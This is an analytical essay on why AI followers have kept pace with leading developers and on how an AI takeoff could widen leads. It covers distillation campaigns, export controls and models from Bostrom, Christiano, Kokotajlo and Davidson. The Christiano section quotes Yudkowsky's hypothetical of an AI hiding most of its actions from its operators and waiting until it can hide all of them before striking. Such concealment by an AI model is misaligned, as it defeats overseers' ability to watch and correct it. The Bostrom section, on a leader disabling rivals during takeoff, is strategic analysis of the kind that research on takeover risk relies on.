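Epoch AI finds no reason to think that discovery favours poorer developers, and doubts that copying favours them by much. Distillation probably does favour them, and may let a follower approach the leaders' abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for the whole gap, though it describes the evidence as limited and allows for exceptions after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

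This conclusion is compatible with a steady lag of six months, because a follower can keep a constant distance without closing the gap in computing power. If capability depends only on effective compute, and both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate,

time lag in years = log(remaining compute gap)/log(yearly growth factor).

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is one year behind. If distillation triples the follower's effective compute, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold and the lag to just over six months. The growth rate is invented, so the match with the measured lag isn't evidence for the theory. But the example shows that a follower can keep up by making up only part of the compute gap.

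Followers' lag would grow if the gap in computing power did. The gap in computing power used for training has grown somewhat, but Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap has not changed much, which would explain why the lag has not changed much either.

### Shared ideas and published research

Developers often arrive at similar methods because they start from the same research. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, recounts that by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing work on giving models more computing time while they answer, which is the idea behind reasoning models. When OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, that September, its competitors already had much of what they needed to build their own, so their quick response was only partly imitation.

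Smaller developers also contribute to the methods that all developers share. DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts, as well as a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) that requires less computation. Epoch AI suggests that limited resources may even encourage such work, because a risky idea that fails wastes less money in a small training run than in a large one.

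However, testing ideas takes computing power, and AI developers use most of theirs for experiments. Some methods also help more at larger scale, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Transformer-based language models, the laws that relate a model's size to its performance, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. The leaders benefit from publication too, since they can read DeepSeek's papers and inspect its open models. Shared research therefore saves followers from starting from scratch, but it can't explain how they offset a tenfold handicap.

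### Staff moves and the knowledge that something can be done

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished methods with them. Such *spillovers* of ideas from one developer to others are hard to measure. One economics paper that Epoch AI cites found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. Although market value doesn't measure capability, an effect of that size doesn't suggest that spillovers could replace nine tenths of a developer's computing power.

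Staff moves may even favour the leaders. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves are therefore a more plausible explanation for parity among American companies than for China's ability to keep up.

In April, Epoch AI wrote that the results of Meta's large hiring spree remained to be seen. By November, Meta had climbed to second place in Arena's votes. The new staff probably made much of the difference, since Meta already had plenty of chips when its Llama 4 models fell behind. However, it was also spending heavily on data centres at the same time.

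A developer's success can also help rivals who learn nothing about its methods, because once they know an approach works, they can put their effort into it without fearing a dead end. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because several runners broke four minutes soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

Followers have also come close outside language models. A small academic team took less than seven months to build RoseTTAFold, a system similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked and knew the broad outline of its design, but not the details. RoseTTAFold scored 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and used about half as much computing power.

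Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. If the estimate is right, better methods made up for the tenfold gap, at least on some benchmarks. Epoch AI also heard a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Neither case shows how much it helped competitors to know that the approach worked, because they could also draw on published research and, in R1's case, possibly on the outputs of American models.

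A follower needs time to use a new method, no matter how it learns of it. If a new training run takes three months, the leader gains a three-month lead even if the follower understands the method on the first day. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that learning from others saves them only part of the research.

### How much distillation can transfer

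Distillation can pass on abilities without revealing the methods that produced them. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on about 800,000 of R1's answers, about 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI compares the results by the number of active parameters, the adjustable values a model uses for each token. AIME, like MATH, is a mathematics test.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
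|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student reached 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 per cent on AIME and GPQA. An easy test can therefore make distillation look more complete than it is. The estimated savings in computing power are also larger on the easier test. To reach the students' GPQA scores without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much computing power for *pretraining*, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. To reach their MATH scores, it would have needed at least 100 times as much.

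There is less evidence on how distillation affects broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements contributed, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a smaller model that OpenAI distilled from a larger one, only about 56 per cent of the time. The best American model would win about the same share of votes against the best Chinese one on Arena, so a smaller, distilled model could look nearly equal to a leading one there. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation can cut the computing power needed several-fold, even across a wide range of tasks.

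Distillation is only a partial substitute. A student model much smaller than its teacher loses abilities, and distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. Followers probably still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get models that reason well in many settings. They also need access to the teacher model, which a leader can withhold.

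### Do open models catch up twice as fast each time?

Cloutier and colleagues seem more optimistic about followers than Epoch AI is. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic work, in which models carry out long tasks with tools. At the start of each era, a closed developer jumps ahead, and then others work out what it did. Cloutier and colleagues report that the time open models took to match the first closed model halved from each era to the next.

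They chose the models based on what they took to be expert consensus, and the benchmarks based on taste and popularity. For each benchmark, they set the era's best result to 100 and scaled the others to it, then averaged the benchmarks with equal weight. The last column of the table below divides each catch-up time by the average interval between that era's leading closed models, which Cloutier and colleagues put at 213, 120 and 51 days.

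| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months | Leaders' release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 3.6 |

Catch-up times fell, but the leaders' releases sped up at least as much. Open models now reach an old target sooner, but by then the leaders have set two or three new ones. The shorter catch-up times are therefore consistent with Epoch's roughly constant lag, which compares followers with a moving frontier.

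The halving depends on where each era starts. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Claude Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks. But they use benchmark scores to decide when an open model had caught up with Opus. If GPT-5.2 is the target, the catch-up time falls from 8.5 months to 6, which is well short of halving.

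The catch-up time for the first era is just as sensitive to the choice of models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an easy target, since OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 within weeks of it. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, far above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so an open model that SemiAnalysis did not test may have passed 75.7 earlier. The gap nearly closed much sooner for GPT-4o, the last leading model of that era, with DeepSeek-V3 coming within 1.4 points of it after about seven months. By that comparison, followers caught up no more slowly in the first era than in the second.

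Scaling each benchmark to its best result can also change the order of the models, because it gives more weight to tests on which every score is low. A third model's results can therefore determine which of two others is ahead. Suppose an open model scores 60 and 30 on two tests and a closed model scores 50 and 38. If a third model scores 100 on both tests, the open model leads by an average of 45 to 44. If the third model scores 100 on the first test but only 50 on the second, the closed model leads by 63 to 60.

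Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide, since they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their index. They also consider whether catch-up in the agentic era looks faster because safety testing delays American releases. They reject this explanation because such delays are not new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after training, compared with their estimate of 114 days for the Mythos class of models. This comparison answers the objection about the trend, but release delays can still make the followers' lag look shorter than it is.

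### The dispute over distillation

American companies say that followers have caught up partly by copying from their models, against their rules. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest model outputs. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models.

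The alleged scale then grew. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) covers a letter that Anthropic sent to American senators in June. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* give figures from another report in September.

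| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | nearly 29 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12 million |

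To estimate how much data MiniMax obtained, Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, MiniMax had collected 130 billion tokens from Claude by February, while DeepSeek had collected about 1.5 billion, less than the 4 billion in its own experiment with R1. These figures suggest that Claude's outputs plausibly helped MiniMax but only weakly explain DeepSeek's success, though DeepSeek may also have trained on other models' outputs.

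Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to serve customers rather than to train models, secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. If so, a test of Kimi run through Moonshot's service could have measured Claude instead. An evaluator can avoid this by running the open weights directly.

On 8 September, three American security agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

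The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because heavy use of distillation does not show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. The agencies' dates also raise doubts. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which both came out after mid-2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. Outputs from most of the listed models could have helped only later versions of R1 and V3.

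The agencies claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Fable 5 became public on 9 June and K3 came out in July, so Moonshot had less than two months to use it. That is enough time for some *post-training*, which refines a finished base model for particular tasks, but hardly enough to build the base model.

Moonshot denied in July that K3's performance came from distillation and credited its own innovations, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times. Beijing called the agencies' accusations unfounded, but its reply, reported by The Korea Times, mainly defended distillation as common practice. In NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, based on a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese documents, an American official says Washington regards industrial-scale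 distillation as the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Most of the evidence comes from parties with an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. Other evidence includes published papers on distillation among the Chinese documents, such as one in which university researchers used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model. Epoch AI also cites comparisons of the words and phrases that models tend to use, which suggest that DeepSeek switched from using OpenAI's outputs to using those of Google's Gemini, but it is unsure how much weight to give them. Large-scale distillation almost certainly took place, but how much it helped followers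 keep up is still unknown.

### What happened when the leaders defended themselves

Developers are trying to make distillation harder, and the results could show how much followers depend on it. In February Anthropic described stricter identity checks, information sharing with other companies, and software that detects suspicious patterns of use. The security agencies went further in September. They suggested that companies limit the depth of reasoning in answers to suspected distillers, or switch those users to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and that leading developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning.

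*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report of 26 November in The Business Times, described the first reported effects of the safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

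These accounts are the best available evidence that distillation matters, since losing an unimportant source of data should not delay a model. But they are a few anonymous statements, and GLM-5.5 might be late for other reasons, such as its size. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in late November.

Followers can also change which models they distil. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was distilling Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. As data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, Moonshot reportedly began to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. A close race among the leaders helps followers because they need only one good model that is poorly protected against distillation. If a single developer had a much better model and kept it private, switching would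 not help.

### Money, chips and export controls

Similar access to money and chips is probably the simplest reason for near-parity among the largest American companies. Chinese developers have more restricted access to chips, because since 2022 the United States has required licences to ship advanced ones such as Nvidia's H100 to China. Many developers got around this by renting computing power in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for such rentals too, above roughly 750 H100s.

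VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. GLM-5.5 was therefore already late when the rule began to take effect, so its delay up to November is weak evidence of the rule's impact. One source said the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

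Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that defences against distillation take effect sooner than limits on rented chips because they hamper post-training for intermediate releases. The chip limits, he said, hamper the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If he is right, the full effect of the November rule would show only in the next generation of models.

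Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent abroad. The Business Times cites a person with knowledge of its operations as saying that losing all overseas access could stretch the usual six months between major releases to twelve or more. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. If each new Kimi model matches what the leader had six months earlier, Moonshot's lag starts at six months on release day and grows until the next release, reaching twelve months if releases are six months apart and eighteen if they are a year apart.

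China's overall lag would grow less between one lab's releases if other Chinese developers released strong models in that time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, so the failure of one or two would not remove China from the frontier. Having many developers protects China against one company's mistakes, but much less against a shortage that affects many companies at once.

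Chinese chips are the main alternative. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). By June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan had trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul reports, and it became one of the three most used models on OpenRouter. Such training is therefore possible, but the model's popularity does not show that it was near the frontier. The hardware gap is still large. Nvidia's Rubin chip does 17 to 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, based on figures from Tom's Hardware.

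Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch to Chinese hardware could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Export controls could therefore lengthen the lag for a few years and make China a more independent pole later.

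### How the causes would respond to speed and secrecy

Distillation is the cause most likely to have helped followers more than leaders, and among the easiest for leaders to stop. Independent invention is the hardest to stop, but it requires experiments, which favour whoever has the most computing power. That advantage would grow if AI did more of the research, because the leaders could run more copies of better models. The entries on speed and secrecy below are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

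| Cause | Must the leader release or publish? | How long it takes | Would a faster pace weaken it? | Would greater secrecy weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent invention | No | Unpredictable, sometimes almost simultaneous | Somewhat, if the leader can run far more experiments | Hardly |
| Published research | Yes, it must publish | About three months for a training run, plus experiments | Yes, because the leader gains more during those months | Yes, strongly |
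| Staff moves | No | Probably months, but without good measurements | Yes, because recruits' knowledge goes out of date sooner | Somewhat, if few employees know each method |
| Knowing that something can be done | Yes, though an announcement is enough | Two weeks (by rumour) to four months for reasoning models, seven months for AlphaFold 2 | Yes, because followers still have to develop and train a model | Yes, if the leader hides its success |
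| Distillation | Yes, it must give access to the model | A day to switch teachers, then weeks or months of post-training | Less than the others, while leaders keep releasing models | Yes, strongly |
| Money and chips | No | Months to rent chips, years to build a chip industry | Yes, if faster progress rewards the largest stock of chips | No, but export controls would |

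## Theory: what happens to a lead when progress speeds up

Faster progress would weaken most of the causes that have let followers keep up. Even if a follower's lag stayed the same in months, the follower would be further behind in capability. A six-month lag is a small handicap when capability doubles every two years and a very large one when it doubles every month.

### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag

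In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between rivals. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other has begun. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will have an overwhelming lead at any point. For a takeoff of intermediate length, either could happen.

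To estimate the usual lag, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First to have it | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
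| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

Bostrom concludes that strategically important projects typically have lags of a few months to a few years. Chinese AI developers lag by about half a year, which is within this range. But six cases from a single rivalry are a small sample, and the longest lag is sixty times the shortest. All six technologies also required new hardware. Bostrom's closest example to pure software is public-key cryptography. British government cryptographers had known its main methods since the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

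Two projects can also go through a takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with the leader starting six months ahead. An AI needs nine months to reach the *crossover*, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower started in month 6, so it doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use this time to disable its rivals and make its lead permanent.

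Copying reduces a lead, but Bostrom doubts that copying always gets easier as the lead grows. A developer that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider in front. Leaks could also become rarer if AI systems did most of the leader's work, because rivals could not hire them away. Hiring each other's staff, which has helped American developers keep up with one another, would then matter much less.

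### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects the world to change a great deal before anyone has superintelligence. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the full version, because the worse one is easier to build, and that it would make the economy grow almost as fast and give almost as much military power.

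As Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs the argument, it follows that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can defend themselves fairly well. They will also soon reach the leader's present capability, although by then the leader will have moved further ahead.

Yudkowsky rejects the second premise in a written commentary and debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argues that an AI with 95 per cent of the necessary technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Some abilities also matter only past a threshold. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of them before striking.

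Christiano responds to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas developers work on it directly, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly. This is convincing for programming and other tasks that customers pay for, because developers constantly track their progress on them, but less convincing for an ability nobody sells, such as concealment. Christiano himself calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the pattern of gradual improvement.

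Even if both premises are true, they do not guarantee near-parity. They imply that a slightly worse AI will exist shortly before the best one. A rival has that AI only if it trails the leader by much less time than AI takes to improve substantially.

Bostrom and Christiano could also each be right about a different period. Issawiki describes a takeoff that is gradual until AI approaches human-level generality and becomes very fast once it crosses some threshold. Then the years before the threshold would look as Christiano expects, and the weeks after it might look like Bostrom's fast takeoff.

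### Two developers on the same path

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the follower L months behind, and each one's pace depends only on its own AI and resources. The lag then stays at L months whatever the shape of the path, because the follower repeats what the leader did L months earlier. The ratio between their capabilities, however, depends on the pace.

The simplest path is exponential growth, in which capability doubles every D months. If the leader's capability at time t is A₀ × 2^(t/D), the follower's is A₀ × 2^((t−L)/D). Dividing the first by the second gives

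leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/D).

For a lag of four months, the ratio is as follows.

| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 2 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 16 |

The first row shows why Christiano's slow takeoff seems safe for followers. If capability doubled only once a year, as world output does at the end of his slow period, a four-month lag would leave a follower only slightly behind. But AI capability could double much faster than the economy, and in the last row the follower is no longer "almost as capable" as the leader.

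Growth may also feed on itself, because a more capable AI can do more of the research that improves it. A simple equation for self-accelerating progress is

dA/dt = kA²,

where A is capability and k is a constant. Each time capability doubles, its growth rate doubles as well. The solution is A = 1/(k(T − t)), which becomes infinite at time T. If the leader has τ months left before T, the follower has τ + L months left before its own path diverges, so the ratio is

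(τ + L)/τ = 1 + L/τ.

If the follower lags by four months, the leader is 1.33 times as capable as the follower when the leader has 12 months left, and 5 times as capable when the leader has one month left. Someone comparing the two developers a year before the end would therefore see near-parity, even though the same four-month lag later gives the leader a fivefold advantage.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a more detailed curve of this kind. Outside effort doubles an AI's capability every 18 months until the crossover, after which the AI's own contribution drives its capability to infinity within another 18 months. With a four-month lag between two AIs, Bostrom's equation makes the leader about 1.45 times as capable as the follower when the leader is 12 months from that point, and about 5.4 times as capable when it is one month away. These ratios are close to those from the simpler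 formula.

A fixed lag leaves a smaller capability gap if progress has only just sped up. With one month left on the simpler curve, the leader's capability is growing fast enough to double in about three weeks. If it had grown at that rate throughout the previous four months, it would be 55 times the follower's, but it grew much more slowly for most of that time, so it is only 5 times the follower's.

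These formulas are illustrations, since no real quantity becomes infinite. Growth must slow as developers run short of chips or approach the physical limits of computing. If the leader stopped at such a limit, the follower would reach it L months later and the two would be equal again. The leader's advantage before then, and its ability to use that advantage in time, depend on how it converts capability into power.

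The follower may also progress more slowly than the leader, since Chinese developers have far less computing power than the American leaders. If each doubling takes the leader four months and the follower five, the follower's lag grows by a month with each doubling.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a lead could become decisive even in a slow takeoff. He accepted Christiano's picture of a much faster Industrial Revolution and asked how long a lead a state would have needed in the original one. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, steamships with iron hulls had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster, and that leads of that length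 are fairly common among technology projects.

Kokotajlo also argued that a lead could last. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would be much as they are now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Investors or governments could support the leading project for several years while it kept its discoveries secret. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

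One of his calculations overstates the danger. In his scenario the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

Christiano objected that a developer who refuses to sell its technology earns less and so falls behind in computing power. Another commenter pointed out that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works. Developers of closed models do this today, although selling access still carries some risk for a leader because competitors can train their own models on its model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

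Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), that he had made a different mistake by confusing leads in ideas with leads in clock time. He compared the race to two identical cars that accelerate on the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. The formulas above describe this situation, in which each developer makes its own progress.

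Then he supposed that nine tenths of the leading car's acceleration came from a strong wind that pushed both cars equally. The distance between the cars would grow only slightly, but the gap in seconds would shrink greatly, because the second car would cover that distance much faster. The wind stands for discoveries available to everyone.

With such *shared progress*, the calculation is

time lag = leader's secret ideas / ideas the follower gains per month.

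Suppose the leader has 400 secret ideas and the follower gains 100 ideas a month, nearly all from public sources. The lag is then four months. If the follower's rate rises to 1,000 ideas a month and the leader still has 400 secret ideas, the lag falls to 0.4 months, or about 12 days.

Keeping some ideas secret would not change this result much. Suppose that, at the faster pace, both developers gain 900 public ideas a month, and that the leader also discovers 100 secret ideas a month and the follower 80. After a year the leader's advantage has grown from 400 ideas to 640. But the follower now gains 980 ideas a month, so it would need only about 20 days to gain 640, a much shorter lag than before progress sped up.

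Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive strategic advantage was possible, and wrote that it would probably be enough for a single company to make 30 per cent of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also quoted Christiano, whose doubts were mainly about companies, as agreeing that a major state could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

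A reader then asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and that his model had handled this clumsily. He suggested checking whether the number of years needed for a decisive lead had fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year.

If the reader was right, the retraction is less convincing, but that isn't enough to restore the original argument. Suppose that domination requires as many ideas as the world produced in 30 years of industrialization. At ten times the pace, producing them would take three years. But if the extra progress is shared, the leader's existing lead also becomes ten times shorter in time, so the leader is no closer to domination. The 2019 argument works only if the required lead gets shorter while the actual lead doesn't, which means the leader must make much of its progress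 alone.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

What drives a leader's progress partly determines how much of it the leader makes alone. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a model in which capability rises continuously with computing power for training and with better algorithms. It is based on a draft report Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, an American funder.

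*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, summarizes the results of Davidson's model, which measures the takeoff by how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's estimates range from a factor of ten to a billion, and he puts the most weight on about 10,000. For comparison, Alexander puts the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at a factor of 100. In the model, this transition from 20 per cent to all jobs takes about three years, and clearly superhuman AI follows within another year.

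If effective compute grows by a factor of 10,000 in three years, it grows tenfold every nine months on average. At this pace, a follower six months behind has about a fifth of the leader's effective compute. If the share of jobs that AI can do also rises evenly, the follower's AI can do about 87 per cent of jobs when the leader's can do all of them. Davidson's assumption of continuous progress therefore supports Christiano's view that runners-up will have nearly comparable AI, at least at the average pace.

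The pace is unlikely to be even, because AI also speeds up AI research. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the research work in no time and that people do the rest as fast as before. Research then goes

1/(1 − f)

times as fast. If the leader has automated 20 per cent of the work and the follower 10 per cent, their speed-ups are 1.25 and 1.11, a small difference. At 90 and 80 per cent, the speed-ups are 10 and 5. The follower is still ten percentage points behind, but the leader's research now goes twice as fast. A lag that hardly matters in the early stages of automation can thus matter a great deal near the end. The formula exaggerates this effect, because AI systems need time and chips to do their share of the work.

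Limits on computing power both help and hurt a follower. A leader can't multiply its chips overnight, however good its AI is, so followers have more time to respond. But a follower with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally good AI researcher, and it can't close the chip gap quickly either. In Davidson's model, early successes also attract investment, which would widen the gap if most of the money went to the leaders.

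### Acceleration through software alone

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, have asked how far progress could accelerate without additional chips. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a point at which AI can do all AI research. Better software then lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further. But new ideas usually become harder to find, so the effect of this feedback depends on the *returns to research effort*, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

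Suppose that twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, and that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one, and the workforce is twice as large. The time for each doubling is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2

times the time for the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, doublings come faster and faster, and if r is below 1, they slow down.

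In the next table, the leader's first doubling takes four months, and the follower follows the same path four months later. After that first doubling, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 in every row.

| Returns to research effort (r) | Time for leader's fifth doubling | Leader's advantage after fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 months | 1.03 times |
| 1 | 4 months | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 month | 7 times |

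The same lag leads to near-equality in the first row and a sevenfold gap in the last. Even with an r of 2, progress accelerates less than under dA/dt = kA², which this model produces only if ideas never get harder to find.

According to Eth and Davidson, evidence on how research effort has improved AI algorithms suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this simple model means an r above 1. They also consider two further bottlenecks: training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often takes a lot of computing power. They find possible ways around both, but it isn't known whether these would work well enough. If experiments remained the bottleneck, additional AI researchers would add little, and each developer's stock of chips would matter more than a short lead in software.

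*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates the size of the acceleration. Its model has four main inputs: the initial speed-up when AI takes over AI research, the returns to research effort, the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and the loss from having more researchers work in parallel. The last two weaken the feedback, because software can't be improved indefinitely and ten times as many researchers achieve less than ten times as much if they duplicate one another's work.

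Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it will compress more than ten. Growth in computing power during that time would add to these gains.

A follower might be six months behind a leader that then makes three years of progress, measured at the old rate, in one year. If the follower speeds up in the same way six months after the leader, it ends the year one and a half years of progress behind, although its time lag is still six months. If it does not speed up, it ends the year two and a half years of progress behind. The size of the gap thus depends heavily on whether the follower can automate its own research soon after the leader does.

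Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. The practical meaning of a given increase is also hard to picture. They cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might give a developer a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings and a sixteenfold lead is only four, so a developer with that lead would probably have several times as many AI workers as the follower, with smaller advantages in speed and quality, rather than workers who are each sixteen times as clever.

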